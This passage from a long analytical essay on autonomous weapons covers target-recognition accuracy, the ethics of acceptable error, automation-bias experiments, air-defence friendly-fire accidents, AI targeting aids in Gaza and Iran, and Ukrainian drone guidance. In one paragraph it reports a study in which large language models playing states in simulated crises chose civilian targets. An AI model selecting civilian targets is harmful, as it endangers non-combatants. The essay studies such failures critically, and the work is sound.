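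Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. If the training data showed most vehicles from the new angle but left out a few, the network did even worse on those few and usually labeled them as familiar vehicles. This would be dangerous in a weapon, which might label an unfamiliar farm vehicle as a familiar launcher.

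These figures show that a score of 97% in one place can be a very poor guide to accuracy in the next. They do not give the error rate of any weapon, because Shaya worked alone, the change of scene involved only civilian vehicles, and choosing among 40 types is harder than separating tanks from everything else.

An enemy weakens the inference further because he does not pick situations at random. If a weapon errs in one scene out of 10,000 and the enemy finds out what is special about that scene, he can recreate it every day. He might paint a tank to look like a truck, or set up decoys that draw fire onto a village. The Pentagon's directive counts decoys and false signals among the causes of failure and rightly requires tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can try only the tricks they think of. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists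 accuracy, performance in unfamiliar conditions and resistance to interference as separate goals, and success at the first is no evidence of success at the other two.

Finally, a clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. The Congressional Research Service explains that under the directive, a weapon that changes through machine learning must be tested again. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly, which makes sense if the enemy keeps changing tactics. The two requirements are hard to meet together, because an army that updates its drones every week cannot run 30,000 new field trials each time. It can rerun old test images on the new software, which would show whether the drone has lost an ability it used to have, but not whether it has learned something like the rule about white pickups.

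### Other measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 military video frames of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks. The researchers, from European research institutes and arms companies, had recorded the frames in France and Norway, and no public model could have trained on them. They tested the detectors both as published and after extra training on civilian drone footage.

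Their measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when software finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3%. No detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air, which are mostly what a searching drone sees.

The scores may understate the software's ability because a detector could lose marks for finding a tank but leaving the gun barrel outside the box it drew. A more important problem for distinction is that Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and buses into a single class called "vehicle", which inflates the scores because a detector did not have to tell a tank from a bus. The researchers conclude that armies still need to train such software on military images, and a weapon trained that way would presumably do better.

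Results for planning software look much more favourable. The US Air Force ran an experiment in which six industry teams and one of its own used AI tools to draw up courses of action in simulated combat. The problems included protecting a disabled Navy vessel (Breaking Defense, 2026). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of these were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

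The comparison is between the best machines and typical people, and it comes from the Air Force's own public affairs office. The simulation did not fully model weather, and a tactically valid plan may also be unlawful. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports a more modest result from an earlier experiment, in which software chose weapons for targets already identified and was about as accurate as people. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, so reliability can depend heavily on a detail that a commander would never see.

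Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested the legality of targets chosen by three large language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acting as states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Drinkall does not claim that his results predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945 and still found severe gaps in their abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that even the most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

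None of these studies measured a weapon in service. To work out how often such a weapon attacks wrongly, an outsider would need its false alarm rate in the places where an army uses it, and the mix of objects there. Published work often gives too little information for this. Only members of the European project can use Liezenga's images, Henley does not give the number of plans, and the full Defense Science Board report is classified. The Pentagon's directive requires officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but contains no figures. Hit rates of drones in Ukraine would not show how often they attack wrongly, because a drone can accurately hit the wrong target.

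### Acceptable error as an engineering tolerance

Even perfect data would not settle how much error is acceptable. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, address this question by comparing an autonomous weapon to a bridge. Society decides how strong a bridge must be by weighing the cost of a stronger one against the danger of a collapse. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it falls because a driver took a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, possibly nobody is to blame, because building it to withstand such a flood would have been wasteful.

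Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for weapons among governments, which must set the standard, engineers, who must build to it, and commanders, who must stay within the conditions it assumes. In their view, anyone who falls short is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame, though somebody may owe compensation. They imagine a standard under which a weapon attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. A single death could not show whether the weapon met that standard, just as one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether a malaria drug causes them too often. Regulators would need to know how many civilians and combatants the weapon had attacked in total.

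Simpson and Müller argue that a foreign army's autonomous weapon can benefit the civilians it endangers, as a bridge benefits the people who risk crossing it, because those civilians are already at risk from human soldiers. They compare the weapon to a dam above a village that used to flood. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the old floods were. They conclude that the weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

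The second condition is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which requires only that failures fall "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It is also stricter than it looks. If a working video link was available, and a person watching the drone's video would have noticed that the mortar barrel was a pipe, then a drone without the link was not as safe as it could have been.

The first condition raises a problem about who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller reject policies that lower the total number of deaths by putting some people in greater danger. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller consider the second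 policy wrong because nobody could justify it to that million.

A weapon could kill fewer civilians in a district than soldiers would and still put some of them in more danger than before, because its errors fall on people who resemble its target profile, such as farmers who carry pipes or drive white pickups. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, regulators would then have to check the risk to each group that the software is likely to confuse with combatants, not only the average for all civilians. That takes many more trials, since the 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately.

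The risk per attack also differs from the risk from the war. If a drone errs half as often as a patrol but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilians face one and a half times the risk. Simpson and Müller's condition covers the total risk because it concerns the danger from military operations as a whole, while laboratory tests measure only errors per image or per shot.

### Better than a human, or good enough

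Simpson and Müller's first condition is comparative, and many defenders of autonomous weapons rely on comparison alone. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, holds that states must deploy such a weapon once it obeys the law of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a remotely piloted drone. It argues that fewer soldiers would then suffer psychological harm or bear moral guilt.

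There is a strong case for comparing an autonomous weapon with the alternatives when an attack will happen anyway, because refusing the more accurate weapon would then kill more civilians. Choosing the alternative to compare it with is difficult. Simpson and Müller use an all-human army, and the APA essay uses a drone with a pilot. Wood proposes comparing soldiers who have autonomous weapons with soldiers who have conventional ones. This is the most useful comparison because people decide where to send either kind of weapon. An army that wants a favourable result can choose whichever alternative performs worst.

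Outperforming a human may also not be enough to justify using a weapon. Suppose that patrols searching for mortar crews attack the right people 40% of the time, and that a drone does so 49% of the time, as in the table above. The drone is better, but more than half of the people it attacks are still the wrong ones, so nobody should make these attacks by either method. Comparing the drone with the patrols leaves out the option of not attacking, which a minimum standard of accuracy would allow for. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I supports such a standard, since it requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, though it does not say how much doubt is enough.

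How reliable a weapon must be depends on what happens if it holds its fire. In an invented example, a ship's radar shows an object that is either a missile, which would kill 20 sailors, or an airliner with 180 people on board. If the captain wants the fewest expected deaths, she should fire only if she is more than 90% sure that it is a missile. If the object could be a friendly jet with a crew of two instead of an airliner, she needs to be only about 9% sure. Anyone who thinks it worse to kill than to fail to save would raise both thresholds. A purely defensive shot can require more certainty than many attacks do.

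If people apply the absolute standard alone, they could forbid a weapon that errs in 5% of attacks and leave the army to carry out the same attacks with artillery that errs more often. It works better to use the absolute standard to decide whether the evidence justifies any attack, and the comparative standard to choose among the available weapons.

Simpson and Müller set out to answer Sparrow's objection about responsibility, but his view of reliability in *Robots and respect* is close to theirs. He thinks that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but he does not think the arguments about reliability rule out limited roles against particular kinds of target. Simpson and Müller's easiest cases are air combat, the deep sea and nearly uninhabited land, where there are few civilians to mistake for a target. They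 also predicted in 2015 that within a decade weapons might be able to tell armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary trucks on the border of eastern Ukraine. Shaya's results do not refute that prediction, but they suggest testing such a weapon there, in every season and at the height it will fly, before anyone relies on it.

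## Human oversight under time pressure: experiments and accidents

Nobody can test a weapon in every situation where it may be used, so armies often count on a person to catch the errors that testers missed. How well this works depends on how much time the person has and how readily she overrules a machine. Psychologists have run experiments on people's willingness to overrule machines. Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades, and their accidents show what can go wrong when time is short.

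### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information, time and authority. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts add that she must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target instead of just trusting it. They divide the information she needs into how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and what is happening around the system.

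The captain of a ship with an automatic gun, for example, has to know that the gun measures an object's speed and course but not its nationality, and that a friendly helicopter is due back at four o'clock. She must be allowed to switch the gun off without asking an admiral. She also needs evidence from another source, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or a lookout with binoculars, because if everything she knows about an object comes from the screen that labels it a missile, she has little basis for disagreeing.

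A rough calculation shows how little time she may have. A cruise missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. A radar *h*₁ metres above the water can detect an object at a height of *h*₂ metres from about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres away. For a radar at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 25 kilometres. Suppose that the captain wants to destroy the missile while it is still 10 kilometres away, using an interceptor that flies at 900 metres per second. The interceptor takes 11 seconds to get there, which leaves the following:

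| Speed of the incoming missile | Time from detection to impact on the ship | Time to identify it and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound | 83 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 28 seconds | 6 seconds |

If four missiles arrive together, the crew has a quarter of that time for each. A gun that opens fire at two kilometres has less than seven seconds to stop even the slower missile, which is too short for anyone to scrutinise much. However, most of the accidents described below involved aircraft with people on board, and the weapon crews had more time to identify them than these missiles would allow.

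### Experiments with advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People may fail to act because no alarm went off, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

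Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An adviser, described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

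Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those advised by an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people trust an algorithm's advice more than knowing nothing about it does.

Switching answers is an imperfect measure of bias, because someone who replaces a wrong answer with a right one has used the adviser well. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since in five practice rounds without a time limit they averaged 2.65 correct answers, about what guessing would give (2.5).

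Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, they estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

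This is some evidence that military training helps, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. They were also taking a survey and faced no physical danger.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds in which an algorithm would have advised them. The count of rejections therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start, saw the algorithm agree and kept the same answer.

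In missile defence, rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 shots, 10 of which would hit friendly or civilian aircraft. An overseer who stops 8 of those 10 but also wrongly stops 2% of the other 990 lets about 20 missiles through. In an attack on parked trucks, the same mistaken refusals would only cause delays or missed opportunities. This difference is a better argument for limiting human vetoes in defence than the shortage of time alone.

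Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants unlimited time to decide but removed the evidence beforehand. In their first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was theirs, agreed or disagreed with them at random.

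When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. They also often changed their decision about whether to fire a missile. Participants who reversed their identification were no more confident afterwards, rating themselves at about 49 out of 100 before the robot's advice and 48 after it. Those who kept their first answer had initially been much more confident, at 66.

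The participants were not necessarily foolish to defer to the robot, since nobody had told them it was guessing, and deferring would have made sense if it had been right more than 72% of the time. But it is worrying that they so readily assumed an unproven machine knew better. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real targeting, but real overseers also have to judge targets they cannot inspect.

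People are more sceptical of such advice when asked about it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people may not notice or admit doing so, so experiments that record their choices are better evidence.

Reliable machines may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An army that makes its weapons more reliable, as it should, may therefore have less attentive overseers.

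### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the captain of the American frigate *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet and decided not to fire. The jet hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave its captains in the Persian Gulf more freedom to shoot first.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with weapons control. According to Bode and Watts's summary of the Pentagon inquiry, the plane appeared on radar at 10:47 and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire four minutes later.

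Aegis tracked the plane correctly and showed it climbing. But the system had changed the plane's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the number another American ship was using, and 4474 now belonged to an American attack plane coming in to land on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane descending.

The crew of the *Vincennes* took the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. They counted its failure to answer their radio warnings as a hostile sign, although its pilot was probably not listening to those channels. An officer in charge of air defence could have checked its altitude on a display but did not. The crew of the frigate *Sides*, which had no Aegis but received the same radar data, held their fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Their specialists recognised the civilian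 transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. Four minutes could therefore be enough to judge the aircraft correctly, at least on a ship that was not in a gunfight.

The inquiry found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left this to human judgement. It got the altitude right, but the crew misread it, partly because of how the system presented information. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far in presenting the case as one of distrust, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

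The inquiry concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the crew's errors. The Navy did not court-martial or otherwise punish anyone, but it spent years on research that led to better displays. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Defense Science Board's figures for Iraq in 2003 imply about 4,600 friendly flights for every enemy missile aimed at areas that Patriot batteries defended. That March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British defence ministry inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered such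 missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment was not responding, and the battery had no working link to its headquarters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the system's classification.

On April 2 another Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

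Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. The reason for that habit was the need to intercept ballistic missiles, a task that John Hawley, a Patriot expert quoted by Bode and Watts, considers "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation". In both accidents, however, the victims were flying aircraft, and no ballistic missile was coming.

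The label "missile" misidentified the aircraft and gave the crew the impression that it had almost no time to check. A person who accepts that an object is a missile has already accepted most of the argument for firing at once. No one was held personally accountable, as Horowitz noted, even though people had written the overly broad criteria and chosen the automatic settings.

### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatlha

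On October 12, 2007, a computerised Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa. It malfunctioned, swung around and fired along a row of neighbouring guns. An officer reportedly tried and failed to stop it.

The South African military's inquiry blamed the accident on a mechanical failure, the shearing of a small pin. Early press reports had suggested that the gun's software might be at fault, and writers still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing people. If the inquiry was right, the gun did not select anyone as a target, and the people to question were those who designed and maintained it.

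The accident is therefore weak evidence about machine judgement, but it shows a limit of oversight. Someone on the spot knew the gun was firing at the wrong people and had good reason to intervene, but this made no difference. A mechanical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other guns could have protected them without anyone having to react.

### The jet over the Red Sea

Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been attacking the ships with missiles and drones. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time.

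Much of the equipment that should have prevented the mistake was not working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which recognises friendly aircraft by their coded replies. Link 16, the network on which ships and planes share their positions, had also been unreliable and, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), had gone down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land.

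The people on duty did not know about the IFF fault. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and the jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly planes had landed. The crew misidentified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile, and the captain decided to shoot.

The two men in that jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

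Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* says that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, staying silent and relying too much on the ship's technology. They mostly blamed the captain, whose decision was wrong given all the information available to him. But U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises poor cohesion and a lack of joint training. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

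It is hard to tell what consequences anyone faced. Air Force Times reports that the captain, Justin Hodges, was relieved of his post in January 2025, but The Washington Times says this came after a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved, but it redacted their names and any punishments, and a senior officer told reporters he felt no obligation to publish them. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and by December 2025 it had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy's public account explains the error well enough, but outsiders cannot judge whether the Navy distributed the blame fairly.

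### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, even with little real control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

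The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 fits her description closely. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery destroyed the airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. The battery's operators had received warnings that cruise missiles were coming. They tried to get permission to fire but could not reach their superiors, and they had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the battery was probably in manual mode, because the system would have been unlikely to classify an airliner as a cruise missile under its criteria.

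Iranian leaders attributed the disaster to human error. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the battery's commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. Yet officials had left civilian airspace open while expecting an American attack. Closing it would have kept the airliner off the battery's radar.

Other cases fit this pattern less well. Nobody went to prison for the *Vincennes* or Patriot shootdowns, and neither the operators nor anyone else received much formal blame. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for helping to obtain and deploy the Russian-made Buk missile launcher used to shoot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. The three men had not fired the missile. Prosecutors can prosecute people above the operators if they have evidence of what those people did and the political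 will to use it.

Bode and Watts argue that explanations based on "human error" leave out how the operator's job in air defence gradually changed from active control to passive supervision. As militaries delegated more tasks to machines, they left people with a role that was minimal but impossibly complex. An operator might watch a screen for weeks while nothing happens and then have ten seconds to find a mistake in a process she can't see. Militaries responded with new procedures and training, but never seriously reconsidered this division of work.

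By 2017 at least 89 militaries had air-defence systems with automated features. Bode and Watts argue that the use of these systems created an unspoken norm among states that a reduced human role is appropriate. The norm could weaken any treaty on human control, since a government can argue that decades of existing practice already count as human control. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand the system and the situation and can scrutinise the system's choices.

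The study's history of air defence makes a good case against treating these systems as a model for other weapons, but a weaker case against automation itself. Slower and less automated systems also kill people by mistake, and the study does not compare error rates. It deliberately selected accident cases in which something went wrong, so it does not show how many missiles the same systems stopped.

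### Target selection with time to spare

Lack of time is a much weaker excuse when an army attacks people who are not attacking it. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, a decision-support system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza to propose people as targets.

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Early in the war, they said, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army frequently bombed such people at home at night, because they were easier to find there.

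The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the commanders who set that level bear more of the responsibility than a hurried reviewer does.

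If the officers' account is right, the army was less short of time than a missile crew is. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would occupy about twenty people for a year. That is a heavy burden in wartime, but an army can assign more reviewers or approve fewer strikes, which a captain with six seconds to decide cannot do.

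The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 raises the same question on a larger scale. American forces reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before the war, twenty people in an American army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

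Faster information does not by itself make human review worse. If software saves a staff three hours, they can use the time to check whether a building is still a barracks or to work on more targets. Thousands of strikes in a short time suggest that much of the saved time went to more targets. They don't show that reviewers were careless, since software may have taken over work that never required judgement. To find out, investigators would need to know how long people examined each target, what they looked at besides Maven's output, and how often they rejected its proposals.

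### How much oversight defence needs

Many people think defensive weapons need less human oversight because there is no time for it. This is mostly true at the moment of firing when the target is a real missile over an empty sea. A person who must approve each shot can check very little, and if she wrongly refuses, the crew may die. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for purely defensive weapons used against objects allows for this.

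But the exception only makes sense if the object really is a missile. The crews that fired on the Tornado, the Super Hornets and Flight 752 all believed they were under missile attack, which made a quick decision seem necessary. If a system's own classification is enough to relax human oversight, its errors will remove the check that was supposed to catch them. Permission to fire automatically should therefore depend on facts that people have established separately, such as whether that part of the sky is clear of friendly and civilian aircraft.

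Most of the oversight then takes place in the hours and months before an attack. People have to close the airspace, keep friendly planes in known corridors, make sure the next shift knows when the identification system is broken, and switch off automatic mode when friendly jets return. Defensive use can therefore need less oversight of each shot but still a great deal overall.

The accidents can't show whether defensive weapons go wrong more often than offensive ones, because errors in attack are probably much less visible. Militaries and foreign governments investigate the loss of an airliner or an allied jet at length, partly because the mistake is obvious. When a strike kills the wrong man in his house, the attacker may never find out, or may continue to list him as a militant.

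Supporters of graded accountability demand more checking from attackers, which is fair because attackers usually have more time. But a reviewer could satisfy a rule that merely requires a person to approve each target by spending 20 seconds checking that the target is male. The rule would have to specify what evidence the reviewer must examine, and some of that evidence should come from a source other than the program that proposed the target. Holbrook's participants gave in most easily when they were unsure of what they had seen and could not look again.

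## Operational benefits, and how they are weighed against these requirements

Requirements such as extra reviewers, tests in every season and a working video link cost money and take time, and in a war they can lead to deaths. Armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to act faster, handle many targets at once, resist jamming, keep the army's own soldiers safer, strike more accurately, and be free from fear and revenge. How much these benefits count against the requirements depends on how large the benefits are and how many of them an army could have while a person still chooses the targets.

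### Speed and numbers

The case for speed is strongest in defence, where a ship's crew may have six seconds to decide about a fast missile. When many targets arrive at once, there is even less time for each. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a mass drone attack as a problem of arithmetic, because one operator can deal with only so many targets a minute and the attacker can send more. For example, if an operator needs four minutes to fly an interceptor drone into its target by hand, ten operators could deal with 150 targets an hour. If each operator needs only 30 seconds to mark a target for an interceptor that flies the rest of the way itself, they could deal with 1,200.

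In the Ukrainian interceptors that Defence Blog describes, a person still selects the target and authorises the attack. These drones achieve most of the speed of autonomous weapons without being autonomous weapons. Letting software select the target too would save the remaining 30 seconds. That saving matters a great deal against a supersonic missile, but much less against the propeller-driven Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. A Shahed covers about a kilometre and a half in 30 seconds.

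Attackers also gain from speed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officers, reports that the signal between a small attack drone and its pilot can lag by two or three seconds. A truck driving at 64 kilometres an hour covers 36 to 53 metres in that time. A drone that tracks the truck by itself does not have this delay.

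When an army launches many drones at long range, it can stop choosing individual targets. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites a BBC report in which Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, describes Ukraine's Hornet drones. He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI finds Russian military targets and directs the drones onto them. If he is right, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon used in attack. Coordination between drones is less advanced. Euromaidan Press reports over a hundred missions using software that lets a group of drones decide which strikes first, but adds that building real swarms has proved far harder than anticipated.

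### Jamming

Jamming is mainly a problem for attackers, because defenders can put jammers around whatever they want to protect. According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who steers by radio loses the drone at the edge of that range. If the pilot marks the target from outside the range and the drone then steers itself, the jammer has little effect. Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that one Ukrainian guidance module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres and costs between $50 and $100.

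An army can also avoid jamming by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot can watch and steer until impact. A cable can snag, and it limits the drone's range, so it is no use for a target 100 miles away. But where a cable can reach, jamming is a poor reason to let software choose the target.

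Autonomy has a real benefit over long distances, but it also means losing control of the weapon. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own may make an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expects armies to need operators for at least the medium term.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Most of the Ukrainian data concern first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using video from the drone's camera. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

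The figures come from people with different interests. CSIS interviewed officers, operators and manufacturers. Jajcay (2025) describes his six months as a foreign volunteer on an attack drone team in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Velhan relays *Le Monde*'s report on units that bought the TFL-1, and UNITED24 Media quotes the chief executive of the company that makes it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how the Ukrainian government tested modules from seven companies in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

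| Who gave the figure | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS | 10–20% succeed | 70–80% succeed | Manufacturers sell the technology, and officers want more of it |
| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – | They might welcome better equipment |
| Jajcay | 43% of sorties, or 20–30% including those his team had to decline | – | No product to sell |
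| Soldiers testing the TFL-1 | – | 10 of 10 launches | They were deciding whether to order more |
| A pilot using the TFL-1 in combat | – | About half of 20 strikes | His brigade had bought 100 modules |
| The TFL-1's maker | – | 2–4 times as effective as before | Sells it |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | – | 6 of 7 companies hit at least twice in three attempts | A buyer that wants to expand its use |

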